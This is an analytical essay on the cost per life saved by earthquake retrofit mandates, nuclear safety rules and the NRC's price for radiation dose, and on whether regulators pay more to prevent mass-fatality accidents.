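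RAND examined cost and affordability but not deaths avoided, so we can only calculate a break-even figure. At 4% interest, the 2019 estimates come to $1.4 billion to $5.7 billion a year. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the work would have to save about 140 to 570 lives a year to justify its cost through lives saved alone. California's earthquakes of 1971, 1989 and 1994 killed about 200 people in total. Even an earthquake near Los Angeles that killed 18,000 people, the top of published estimates, would average 90 deaths a year if it happened every 200 years.

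A hospital that keeps working after an earthquake can also treat people injured in other buildings, and it avoids a long closure. Those benefits would have to be very large to bring the cost per life near $10 million. The mandate might also cause deaths if it forces hospitals to close. Government Technology, citing the 2019 study, reported that about a third of California's hospitals were already in financial distress, that compliance could raise this to more than half, and that the state could end up with less hospital capacity. Hospitals pay first, and RAND found it unclear whether patients, insurers or taxpayers would ultimately bear the cost.

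### Los Angeles and its weak ground floors

A much cheaper mandate applies to wooden apartment buildings in Los Angeles whose ground floor is mostly open, usually for parking. In an earthquake, the few walls at street level can give way, bringing down the floors above. Since 2015 the city has required owners to strengthen that one storey within seven years of receiving an order. The storey has to withstand only 75% of the force in the current code, according to Chan's presentation on the ordinance.

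*Los Angeles’ soft-story retrofit ordinance cost $1.3 billion, saves $41 billion* (Porter, 2022) estimates the benefits of the city's ordinance. Owners had strengthened 8,100 buildings with 117,000 homes, at about $11,000 per home. Porter scaled down a county-wide model that combined the federal hazard curves with estimates of damage and injury at each level of shaking. He estimated that the work would prevent 1,500 deaths and a total of 27,000 injuries and cases of post-traumatic stress. It would also avoid $20 billion of repairs and $16 billion of living expenses and other economic losses. He said these estimates could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two.

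The work costs about $870,000 per death avoided if its other benefits are ignored. But the avoided repairs alone are worth 15 times the cost of the work, so the implied net cost per life saved is below zero, as at the Flevoland dike.

Porter's estimates of the benefits look high. Avoided repairs of $20 billion come to about $170,000 for each of the 117,000 homes, though he expects the work to save only 20,000 of them from collapsing or becoming unsafe to enter. He gives no period for the 1,500 deaths. Over a century they would average 15 a year, whereas LAist, a local news site, counts 65 deaths between 1971 and 1994 in collapses of these buildings and of brittle concrete ones, or fewer than three a year. He values all the deaths and injuries at $5 billion, although 1,500 deaths at $10 million each would come to $15 billion; discounting of distant deaths might explain the difference. Still,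 even if the avoided repairs were only a tenth of his estimate, they would exceed the cost of the work.

Owners paid for the work, and the city let them recover part of the cost through rent increases of up to $38 a month. Much of the benefit goes to tenants, and many investors keep a building for only five to ten years, so they may sell before an earthquake. This helps explain why the city had to order the work despite its high apparent return.

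### Portland's brick buildings

Portland, Oregon, has more than 1,600 buildings of unreinforced masonry, mostly brick walls without steel inside them. City of Portland's *Overview of unreinforced masonry (URM) buildings* puts their average age at 90 years and counts more than 7,000 homes in them. In 2016 the city commissioned a cost-benefit analysis of a retrofit mandate from the consultant Kenneth Goettel, which the URM Building Policy Committee (2017) summarised in its report to the city:

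| Building | Cost per square foot | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and places of assembly | $83 | 1.5 |
| Most commercial buildings | $51 to $69 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| Small buildings with more than 10 occupants | $20 | 1.9 |

The benefits include lives saved, each counted at the value of a statistical life (VSL). A benefit-cost ratio above 1 therefore means that the implied cost per life saved, after subtracting property savings, is below the VSL used. The summary doesn't include the number of deaths avoided or the property savings needed to calculate that cost.

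Seattle's analysis of similar buildings had the opposite result, with benefits of only 4.2% of the cost. Goettel (2014), in *Technical Review Comments on the Seattle Unreinforced Masonry Retrofit Policy*, criticised the analysis for counting losses from only three possible earthquakes. It also assumed that owners would repair damaged buildings, when in practice they often demolish old brick ones after damage worth 20% of their value. Changing the discount rate from 7% to 3% and the building's remaining life from 30 years to 50 would raise the benefits to only 9% of the cost, so Portland's favourable result depends on the other corrections too.

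A hypothetical 10,000-square-foot commercial building in Portland shows how much these choices matter. It would cost $3 million to replace and $600,000 to strengthen. Strengthening it lowers its yearly chance of collapse from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. A collapse would kill a fifth of the people inside. Occupancy is averaged over the whole week, so a shop with 30 people in it for 56 hours a week counts as having 10 occupants, and a church with 340 people in it for one hour a week counts as having 2.

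| Discount rate and remaining life | Average occupants | Damage avoided per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, 30 years | 10 | $4,800 | $14 million |
| 3%, 50 years | 10 | $4,800 | $5.8 million |
| 7%, 30 years | 2 | $4,800 | $68 million |
| 3%, 50 years | 2 | $4,800 | $29 million |
| 3%, 50 years | 10 | $19,200 | $1.3 million |

The last row assumes that shaking too weak to collapse the building would still often lead to its demolition, which makes the avoided damage four times larger. The highest cost per life is about 50 times the lowest, for the same building, retrofit and chance of collapse.

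The committee recommended a cheaper standard for most commercial buildings than the one Goettel had analysed, and argued that this would improve the ratio of benefits to costs. In the resolution that followed, the City of Portland conceded that the proposed standards would not prevent most of these buildings from collapsing, so the benefits must be lower too. Until more money was available, the committee would have churches and other tax-exempt buildings secure only their parapets and roofs. The Catholic archdiocese had estimated that a parish would lose 30% of its members and donations if it moved out for ten months.

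Owners would have paid most of the cost and could have passed some of it to tenants. Some might have demolished their buildings instead. Under earlier mandates in California, owners demolished 1% of such buildings in Berkeley, which offered tax rebates and up to ten years to comply. Owners demolished 19% in Los Angeles and 25% in San Diego, which offered no money.

Northwest News Network's *Portland Moves One Step Closer To Mandating Seismic Retrofits* (2018) reported that the city council voted unanimously in June 2018 to have staff draft a mandatory programme. The city changed course in 2019, after owners sued it for devaluing their property. According to OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, officials said a mandate would displace residents and cost the city too much. Under the City of Portland's *24.85.060 Required Seismic Evaluation*, buildings undergoing larger alterations need an engineering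 assessment, but in October 2025 the council suspended this more modest requirement until 2029.

### New Zealand narrows its law

New Zealand tightened its national law after the Christchurch earthquake of 2011, which killed 185 people. Councils had to identify buildings that were weak compared with a new one, and owners had to strengthen or demolish them by a deadline. In 2025 the government announced that it would limit the law to the types of building most likely to kill people, in areas of medium or high hazard.

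The new bill would drop the strength ratings and remove Auckland, the largest city, from the system. In small towns, owners of unreinforced masonry buildings under three storeys would no longer have to do any work, though they would have to secure the façade to get off the official register. New Zealand National Party's *Earthquake-prone buildings Bill passes first reading* (2025) puts the saving outside the main cities at around NZ$1.2 billion. ACT, a governing party that had long opposed the existing law, puts the total saving at NZ$8 billion in a statement published by Scoop as *Earthquake Regulations*.

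At 4% interest, NZ$8 billion is NZ$320 million a year. If a life is worth NZ$10 million, the cancelled work would have had to save 32 lives a year to pay for itself, not counting any property damage it prevented. The country's two deadliest earthquakes, in 1931 and 2011, killed about 440 people in total, or fewer than five a year since 1931. Even if the work could have prevented all those deaths, it would have cost almost NZ$70 million per life. Such a short record may understate what an earthquake under Wellington could do, but the bill mostly exempts less dangerous buildings.

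The figures for Auckland are more extreme. ACT quotes GNS Science, the national geological institute, as suggesting that the law might save three lives there in 10,000 years. At NZ$10 million per life, that is worth NZ$3,000 a year, which justifies spending about NZ$75,000 across the entire city. ACT chose this estimate to support its side of the argument, but the estimate would have to be thousands of times too low for the lives saved to justify a large programme on their own.

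Under the existing law, owners, including the government, paid to strengthen their buildings. ACT says the law left buildings empty in provincial towns because their owners could not afford to strengthen them and heritage rules prevented demolition.

In *Earthquake-prone buildings*, written for the Property Council, Ambepitiya (2026) said that Auckland would leave the system as soon as the bill received royal assent, and that consultation on a new method for identifying dangerous buildings would follow late in 2026. New Zealand Parliament's *Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill* (2026) shows a revised version dated 19 August 2026, with the third reading and royal assent as the last steps before it becomes law. The bill would not relax the rules everywhere, and according to the New Zealand Government disclosure statement, it would move Dunedin and the rest of coastal Otago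 from the low hazard zone to the medium one because seismologists now understand the danger there better.

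## Nuclear plants: design-basis events, safety goals and the price put on radiation dose

Nuclear plants must withstand rarer earthquakes and floods than the buildings around them, because damaged fuel can contaminate land and expose people to radiation far beyond the site. Designers must first show that a plant can withstand a fixed list of accidents and natural hazards, which make up its design basis. Analysts then estimate the chance of worse events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares these estimates with its safety goals and uses a price per unit of radiation dose to help decide whether existing plants need more protection.

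### The design basis and the margin beyond it

The classic design-basis accident is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. NRC rules require the emergency cooling system to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204°C, and engineers must assume that one safety component fails at the same time. Someone at the edge of the site during the worst two hours must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation. A chest X-ray typically gives 0.01 rem (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Regulators chose the list of design-basis accidents by engineering judgement, much as dam engineers chose the probable maximum flood.

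For earthquakes, the design level now has a stated probability. NRC guidance for new plants starts from the shaking that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, and adjusts it for the shape of the hazard curve:

design shaking = S × (0.6 × A^0.8), but never less than S,

where S is the 1-in-10,000 shaking and A is the ratio of the 1-in-100,000 shaking to S. If the rarer shaking is twice as strong, the design level is only 4% above S. If it is four times as strong, as it can be where large earthquakes are very infrequent, the design level is 82% above S. The aim is a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000 that an important structure begins to deform permanently, which is well short of collapse. Regulators in western Europe have agreed on a similar starting point for natural hazards in general, a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 for each design-basis event.

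The flood levels that American plants are designed for have mostly come from the probable maximum flood and similar worst-case estimates. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 showed the weakness of designing for a fixed level. The plant was originally designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and the operator later raised that figure to 5.7 metres. The tsunami that hit the plant flooded ground 10 metres above sea level. The reactors had shut down after the earthquake, but the water disabled almost all the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

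Shaking slightly above the design level usually does little harm, because structures have reserve strength. Designers of new American reactors must show with high confidence that the plant would survive 1.67 times its design shaking. But a flood slightly above the design level can disable several safety systems at once. After Fukushima, the NRC therefore required every plant to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel in an emergency more severe than the design basis. In 1988 it had already required plants to be able to cope for a time without mains power or their main emergency generators.

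### From an event tree to a core damage frequency

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often these protections would fail together. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as a power cut, and ask whether each safety system then works. Each possible answer is a branch of an event tree, and analysts multiply the chances along a path to get the chance of reaching its end.

Suppose an invented reactor loses outside power once in 25 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.04% of power cuts. But if one failure in ten has a shared cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance is

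0.1 × 0.02 + 0.018² = 0.0023, or 0.23%.

The shared causes make a double failure almost six times as likely. The yearly chance that the reactor loses all its main power supplies is therefore 0.04 × 0.0023, or about 93 in a million. It would still have a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, with batteries that can power the pump's controls for eight hours.

| Steam-driven pump | Outside power | Result | Yearly chance |
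|---|---|---|---|
| Works (95%) | Back within eight hours (90%) | Fuel safe | 79 in a million |
| Works (95%) | Not back in time (10%) | Fuel damaged | 8.8 in a million |
| Fails (5%) | Back within an hour (50%) | Fuel safe | 2.3 in a million |
| Fails (5%) | Not back in time (50%) | Fuel damaged | 2.3 in a million |

The two damaging branches add up to about 11 in a million per year, or 1 in 90,000. Analysts repeat this calculation for pipe breaks, fires, floods and earthquakes, and the total is the core damage frequency. They then use a second set of trees for the containment, the strong structure around the reactor, to estimate how often damaged fuel would lead to a large release.

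The first full study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A 1978 review praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Since then, fuel has melted in five large power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, five times the study's estimate, although the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause and Chernobyl was a very different design from American plants.

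The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now relies on these assessments for more of its decisions. Since April 2026, companies have been able to license new plants under an alternative framework that the NRC calls risk-informed and open to any reactor technology.

### The American safety goals

In 1986 the NRC set out how much risk from reactors it considered acceptable. For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of early death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

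These goals are hard to use directly, because checking them means modelling wind, evacuation and cancer for every plant. NRC staff therefore use two working targets, one for core damage and one for a large early release, meaning one big enough and early enough to kill people before they can leave. A 2007 NRC study multiplied each target by a cautious estimate of the chance that such an accident would kill a nearby resident, and showed that the targets are strict enough to meet the goals.

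| | Early death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Safety goal, 0.1% of that | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Working target | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 per year | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Chance that the accident kills a given resident | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting yearly risk | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

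The highest target for large releases that would meet its goal is about 1 in 60,000, and the actual target is close to that. The core damage target is five times stricter than the cancer goal requires. It is also meant to prevent meltdowns in general, including those that the containment holds.

The American goal for early deaths is 20 times stricter than the Dutch limit on flood risk, but it applies to the average nearby resident, while the Dutch limit protects people in the most dangerous neighbourhood. The American goals are policy aims, so a plant that misses one does not automatically break the law.

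Both goals concern individual risk, so they are the same for a plant beside a city as for one in a desert. They include no F-N line and no limit on contaminated land, and they apply to each plant separately. If each of the roughly 94 American reactors had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one meltdown in 40 years would be about 31%.

The NRC chose 0.1% as a policy judgement about what would count as a very small addition to everyday risk. It did not derive the figure from the cost of safer reactors, so the goals alone do not imply a cost per life saved.

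### A price per person-rem

The NRC does have an explicit price for radiation. Its unit is the person-rem, which can be one rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The price is

dollars per person-rem = VSL × chance of fatal cancer per rem.

The multiplication assumes that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Under this linear no-threshold model, a tiny dose to a very large population can cause as many expected deaths as a larger dose to fewer people.

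The first price was not derived this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* traces it to a 1974 hearing on routine releases from reactors. Studies mentioned in the record gave values from $10 to $980 per person-rem, and the commissioners found no consensus. In 1975 they adopted an interim value of $1,000, just above the top of that range. It remained in use for two decades.

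| Year | VSL | Health risk per person-rem | Product | Price adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | None stated | None stated | None | $1,000 |
| 1995 | $3 million | 7.3 in 10,000 | $2,190 | $2,000 |
| 2022 | $9.0 million | 5.8 in 10,000 | $5,220 | $5,200, in 2014 dollars |

With the 1995 risk figure, the original $1,000 corresponds to a VSL of about $1.4 million. In accident studies, the old price had also covered property damage, whereas the $2,000 covered only health effects, so the 1995 increase for health effects was larger than the difference between the two figures.

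The 2022 revision tripled the VSL but used a lower risk figure, which counts only deaths from cancer. With the 1995 figure, which covered a broader range of health effects, the price would have been about $6,600. NRC staff have been working on a separate method for valuing nonfatal cancers.

The revision also followed from Fukushima, which led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review how it accounts for the economic damage from a large release. In its Federal Register notice (2022), the commission told staff to test their results with prices 50% lower and higher, from $2,600 to $7,800. It also provided for a higher price in rare accidents that give some people high doses. That adjustment allows for the greater cancer risk per rem when people receive radiation quickly, but gives an accident no extra weight for killing many people.

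### The backfit rule applied to one reactor

The price matters most when the NRC wants to impose a change, called a backfit, on a plant it has already licensed. If the agency considers the change necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the agency can require it whatever the cost. Otherwise, the backfit rule allows the change only if it would substantially increase safety and the gain justifies the cost.

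Suppose the NRC is considering a portable generator for the reactor in the event tree, which would take over when the batteries ran out and would work four times out of five. The frequency of the 8.8-in-a-million branch would fall to 1.8 in a million per year, reducing the core damage frequency by about 7.1 in a million per year. A meltdown would expose the surrounding population to 1 million person-rem and cause $8 billion of other losses, on and off the site.

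The generator therefore averts about 7.1 person-rem per year, worth $37,000 at $5,200 each, and $57,000 of other expected losses. With 30 years left on the reactor's licence, the present value of these benefits depends on the discount rate and the price of dose:

| Price per person-rem | Benefit at 7% | Benefit at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0.9 million | $1.4 million |
| $5,200 | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
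| $7,800 | $1.4 million | $2.2 million |

If the generator costs $1.5 million over its life, it passes at a 3% discount rate with the current price but would have failed with the old one. At 7% it fails at every price in the table. It prevents an expected 0.0041 deaths a year. Net of the other losses it avoids, the implied cost per life saved is about $4.9 million at 3% and $16 million at 7%.

A real proposal would also have to count as a substantial gain in safety. NRC guidance uses the safety goals to screen out small improvements before anyone compares costs and benefits, and a reduction of 7 in a million might not pass.

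### The dispute over filtered vents

The backfit rule was harder to apply after Fukushima. American utilities had 31 boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima or of a closely related type. These containments are relatively small, so steam and hydrogen from damaged fuel can quickly raise the pressure inside. Operators may then have to open a vent to save the structure, releasing radioactive material. A filter on the vent, often a large tank of water, can trap most of that material except the noble gases.

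In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended requiring filters on all 31 reactors, at about $15 million each. An unfiltered vent strong enough to work after the fuel had melted would cost about $2 million. The staff assumed a core damage frequency of around 1 in 50,000 per year, and conceded that the benefits they could express in money were less than the cost of the filters.

A break-even calculation shows the size of the gap. Spread over 25 years at a 3% discount rate, a $15 million filter costs $860,000 a year. With a yearly accident chance of 1 in 50,000, the filter would have to prevent $43 billion of harm in each meltdown to pay for itself. At 7%, it would have to prevent $64 billion. If the filter averted 500,000 person-rem and $5 billion of property losses per meltdown, its implied cost per life saved at 3% would be about $130 million.

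The staff argued that the calculation left out several important benefits. A filter would add a layer of protection that worked even when the others had failed, and it would guard against errors in the accident estimates. Operators might also vent sooner if they knew it would not contaminate the surrounding land. Several European countries had fitted filters long before Fukushima.

The industry answered that plants could trap much of the radioactive material at lower cost by spraying or flooding the containment with water. Critics of the staff's approach also objected to using unquantified benefits to justify a proposal that had failed the numerical test. If an agency can always give defence in depth enough weight to justify a proposal, the backfit rule no longer limits what it can require.

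Whether a filter was worth its cost therefore depended heavily on how bad the accident would be. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage after Fukushima at ¥13.5 trillion, or nearly $120 billion at the time. A filter that avoided a little over a third of such losses would have met the break-even figure at 3%, even without counting any lives saved. However, Fukushima involved three reactors, and the cost also reflects Japan's choices about evacuation and clean-up.

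In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents and sent the question of filters to a longer rule-making process. They also asked staff for advice on how to use qualitative factors in future. Staff later found that even a high estimate of the cancer risk to nearby residents was less than a tenth of the safety goal. The commissioners ended the rule-making in August 2015 without requiring filters. Their refusal sets only a loose upper limit on what they would pay to save a life, because they doubted the size of the benefit and expected the water-based methods to provide part of it.

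### Published costs for accidents and for routine exposure

Published estimates for nuclear safety measures include some of the highest costs per life saved in any field. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that American reactor-safety rules cost about $2.5 billion per life saved. Such estimates depend on how many deaths accidents would otherwise have caused, so a tenfold error in the assumed accident frequency changes the cost per life saved about tenfold.

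For routine exposure, a 1995 survey of some 500 life-saving measures by Tammy Tengs and colleagues put the cost of controlling radioactive emissions from facilities licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and similar sites at about $2.6 billion per year of life saved. The cost was so high because emissions from these sites were already very low. The NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule of July 2026, cites studies of 412 facilities, most of which exposed the public to no more than 0.001 rem a year and none to more than 0.01.

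Suppose a facility spends $100,000 a year to halve an annual dose of 0.001 rem to each of 1,000 neighbours. That averts 0.5 person-rem and 0.00029 expected deaths a year, at $345 million per life saved. The figure is so high because the facility is paying to reduce an already small risk. It doesn't reflect aversion to accidents that kill many people at once, since no such accident is involved.

According to the NRC, the amounts that plant operators choose to pay to avoid a person-rem of exposure also vary widely and generally far exceed its own official figure. A company that pays $20,000 per person-rem, for example, is spending about $34 million per expected death avoided. Part of this spending may be for other benefits, since high radiation areas slow maintenance and a plant needs more workers if some approach their dose limits.

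How nuclear measures rank against those for other hazards is a separate question, for the comparison of ordinary and mass-fatality risks.

### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law weights the comparison of cost and risk in favour of safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The same test now applies to nuclear operators under the ALARP principle.

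No statute defines how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. In the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested to the Sizewell B reactor inquiry a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested about 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. British regulators have also valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure, because people seem willing to pay more to avoid it. If the usual figure is £2 million, an operator could therefore have to spend up to £40 million to prevent one cancer death in the high-risk case.

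At a 7% discount rate and $5,200 per person-rem, the portable generator costs 1.3 times its benefits. An American regulator would have to reject it on these figures, while a British operator applying a factor of 2 would have to install it.

The nuclear regulator also sets numerical targets for accidents that could kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The total chance of such accidents at a site should be below 1 in 100,000 per year, and the regulator's objective is 1 in 10 million. Between those levels, operators have to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Cost-benefit analysis is only part of the argument, and an operator cannot normally use it to avoid established good practice.

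### The 2026 proposal to drop "as low as reasonably achievable"

The United States has applied a related principle to radiation doses for about 50 years. Plants, hospitals and laboratories must stay under fixed dose limits and also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear model behind it, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

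The NRC's response, published in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026, keeps the model but drops the principle. The agency found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no alternative model ready for use. Zhang (2026) notes in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the president's order had said the existing approach lacked a "sound scientific basis". The general dose limits would stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for the public, although the NRC could approve higher public limits case by case.

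Below the limits, a "graded approach" would replace ALARA. As they do now, workers who expect more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, and employers would have to monitor the doses of those who expect more than 0.5 rem. Planned guidance would also accept $5,200 per person-rem averted as a cost test. An employer could decline shielding that would cost $60,000 and avert 10 person-rem, or $6,000 per person-rem. The $5,200 is in 2014 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would raise it by more than a third, so using it unadjusted would lower the real price.

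The NRC argues that inspectors and operators have turned "reasonably achievable" into a demand for any possible dose reduction. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the change removes ambiguity without lowering safety. The consultant Justin Friedman called ALARA a "moving target" for regulation. Kathryn Higley, who heads a national council on radiation protection, told McDermott that it can leave workers worse off. For example, a worker in a full protective suit and respirator moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the small dose avoided.

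Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that ALARA already allows trade-offs between dose and cost, and that the NRC should improve the principle. Katy Huff, a former head of nuclear energy at the Energy Department, had expected the agency to clarify what "reasonable" meant. Higley likes parts of the proposal but worries about the worker limit of 5 rem. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2 rem a year, and the NRC had declined to match it partly because actual doses were already lower. ALARA helped keep those doses low, so removing it weakens that reason for leaving the limit at 5.

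The planned guidance also has a gap on public exposure. The same cost test would apply only to projected doses of at least 0.025 rem a year, and below that a licensee would not have to analyse further reductions. If 1,000 people each received 0.02 rem, the NRC's own price would justify spending $104,000 a year to eliminate the dose, but the licensee would not have to check whether a cheaper measure existed. The agency argues that projected doses describe a hypothetical, highly exposed person, and that people who actually live near a plant receive far less.

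The proposal would also raise the constraint on radioactive emissions from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC calculates that 70 years at the higher level would add about 0.09 percentage points to a person's 20% lifetime risk of dying from cancer, compared with 0.04 at the present level. The higher dose corresponds to a yearly risk of about 12 in a million, which is six times the cancer safety goal, though the goal applies to the average person within ten miles and the constraint to someone living at the boundary.

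Current guidance sets some dose criteria for design-basis accidents at a quarter or a tenth of the 25 rem limit. The NRC would replace these with a single figure of 10 rem. It would also let some workers receive up to 10 rem in one year if their total dose over five years stayed within the combined limit.

According to the draft analysis, the whole package would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, the savings would outweigh the harm if the changes added less than about 2,000 person-rem a year, or 1.2 expected deaths. The NRC expects current practices and the remaining rules to keep doses far below the limits. If it is right, the harm will be small, but so will the savings at existing plants, which may keep their present programmes. Nieh expects more benefit for companies designing new, smaller reactors.

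The most recent reports still describe the change as a proposal. In late July, McDermott wrote that the NRC expected to finish the rule in the coming months. On 27 August, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the agency was still preparing to make the change. The president's order set a November 2026 deadline for final rules.

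## Whether regulators spend more per life when many would die at once

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than a few severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total (quoted in Rheinberger and Treich, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, 2016). Multiple-fatality aversion means giving more weight to one accident that kills many people than to many accidents that kill the same number in total. If regulators have this aversion, we would expect them to spend more to save a life from a dam failure than from a car crash. Evidence from written rules, actual spending and public surveys suggests, on balance, that there is no general premium for preventing deaths in large accidents, although a few rules do include one.

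### What the slope of a limit line implies

An F-N limit of the form F ≤ C / N^α has a slope of −α on logarithmic axes, so the Dutch line for chemical plants, with α = 2, has a slope of −2. The table compares it with a line of slope −1 that allows the same yearly chance of accidents with ten or more deaths.

| | Accident that kills 10 | Accident that kills 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope −1: highest yearly chance | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
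| Slope −1: expected deaths per year | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Slope −2: highest yearly chance | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Slope −2: expected deaths per year | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

A slope of −1 is neutral because it allows the same number of expected deaths from an accident that kills ten people as from one that kills 1,000. The Dutch line, with a slope of −2, allows only a hundredth as many expected deaths from the larger accident. In effect, it gives each death in the larger accident a hundred times the weight of a death in the smaller one.

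The steeper slope also follows from a rule that limits expected deaths plus a multiple of their standard deviation, one of the approaches Rheinberger and Treich describe. If a site can have only one kind of accident, which kills N people and has a small yearly chance p, the standard deviation is about N√p. On the neutral line, the accidents that kill 10 and 1,000 people both have 0.0001 expected deaths per year, but their standard deviations are about 0.03 and 0.3. These are so much larger than the expected deaths that the rule is almost entirely a limit on N√p. Holding N√p constant requires p to fall with the square of N, which is a slope of −2.

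Regulators disagree about the slope. FERC's line for dams has a slope of −1, and the Bureau of Reclamation tolerates more expected deaths once a failure could kill well over 1,000 people. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that Dutch industrial limits are disproportionately strict on large accidents, while the Dutch cost-benefit analysis for flood defences counts every death equally. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a textbook chapter, describes a proposed national limit for floods that also has a slope of −2. But the societal-risk guideline that officials applied to the new dike standards required nothing extra.

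Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. An F-N limit judges a site only by the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. Consider two invented sites under FERC's limit of 0.001/N:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 | 90 in a million | None |
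| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 | 9 in a million | 11 in a million |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 | 1 in a million | None |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0028 | 0.0011 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Site A's curve touches the line at all three points without crossing it. Site B's curve is a tenth above the line at 100 deaths, so the regulator rejects site B, even though it has fewer than half of site A's expected deaths. Aversion to large accidents can't justify this, because weighting each accident by the square of its deaths makes site A ten times worse than site B.

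Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimise expected disutility instead. To calculate it, regulators would choose a weight for each size of accident, multiply it by the chance of an accident of that size, and add up the results. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the risk analyst Bedford replied that this method estimates those chances from relative frequencies, which is hard to defend for very rare events. Regulators also use F-N limits mainly as a first screen, then compare costs and benefits for the options that pass. This doesn't remove the problem, because site B would fail the screen.

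### When British railways had two prices

An F-N limit doesn't set a price for preventing a death, and it costs nothing where a site already complies. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how British Rail, the former national operator, adopted two such prices in 1994. British Rail used the road value of £715,330 for accidents over which passengers or workers had substantial control, such as single deaths on platforms. It used £2 million, 2.8 times as much, where many people were at risk with little or no control, or where the risk was already high.

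British Rail based the higher figure on the judgement of experienced decision-makers. They considered six factors, including the possible size of the accident, lack of control, dread and the blame the railway would face, so we can't tell from the £2 million how much of the premium was for the number of deaths.

In 2003 the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, dropped the higher value and applied the road figure to every rail accident. Surveys had found little public support for the higher value, and critics had argued that all forms of transport should use the same one.

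The ALARP test for railways still gives some extra weight to large accidents. Under an old rule of thumb used by inspectors, which the regulator appeared to accept in 2013, the disproportion factor is 1 to 2 where individual risk is low and there is no societal risk, and 3 where there is some societal risk. An operator might therefore have to spend 1.5 to 3 times as much per life where there is societal risk than where there is none. Jones-Lee and Spackman add that considerations outside cost-benefit analysis give rail safety a higher priority than road safety in practice.

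### League tables of life-saving costs

If governments generally paid more per life to prevent mass deaths, comparisons across many safety measures might show it. Tammy Tengs and colleagues published the best-known comparison, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, in 1995. They collected published American economic analyses of 587 measures and, where they could, revised the estimates to use the same definition of net cost per year of life saved.

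| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2.8 million |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life. To compare these figures with a cost per life, we need to know how many years each prevented death adds. Jones-Lee and Spackman give the average age of people killed on British roads as 42. If each would have lived another 40 years, $48,000 per year of life is about $1.9 million per life.

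Aversion to mass deaths can't explain why the median for toxins is 58 times the median for injuries, because toxins mostly kill people one at a time, often years after exposure. The survey's figure of $2.6 billion per year of life for radioactive emissions also concerns routine releases. Treating it as the cost of preventing a meltdown would greatly overstate what the United States pays to avoid disasters.

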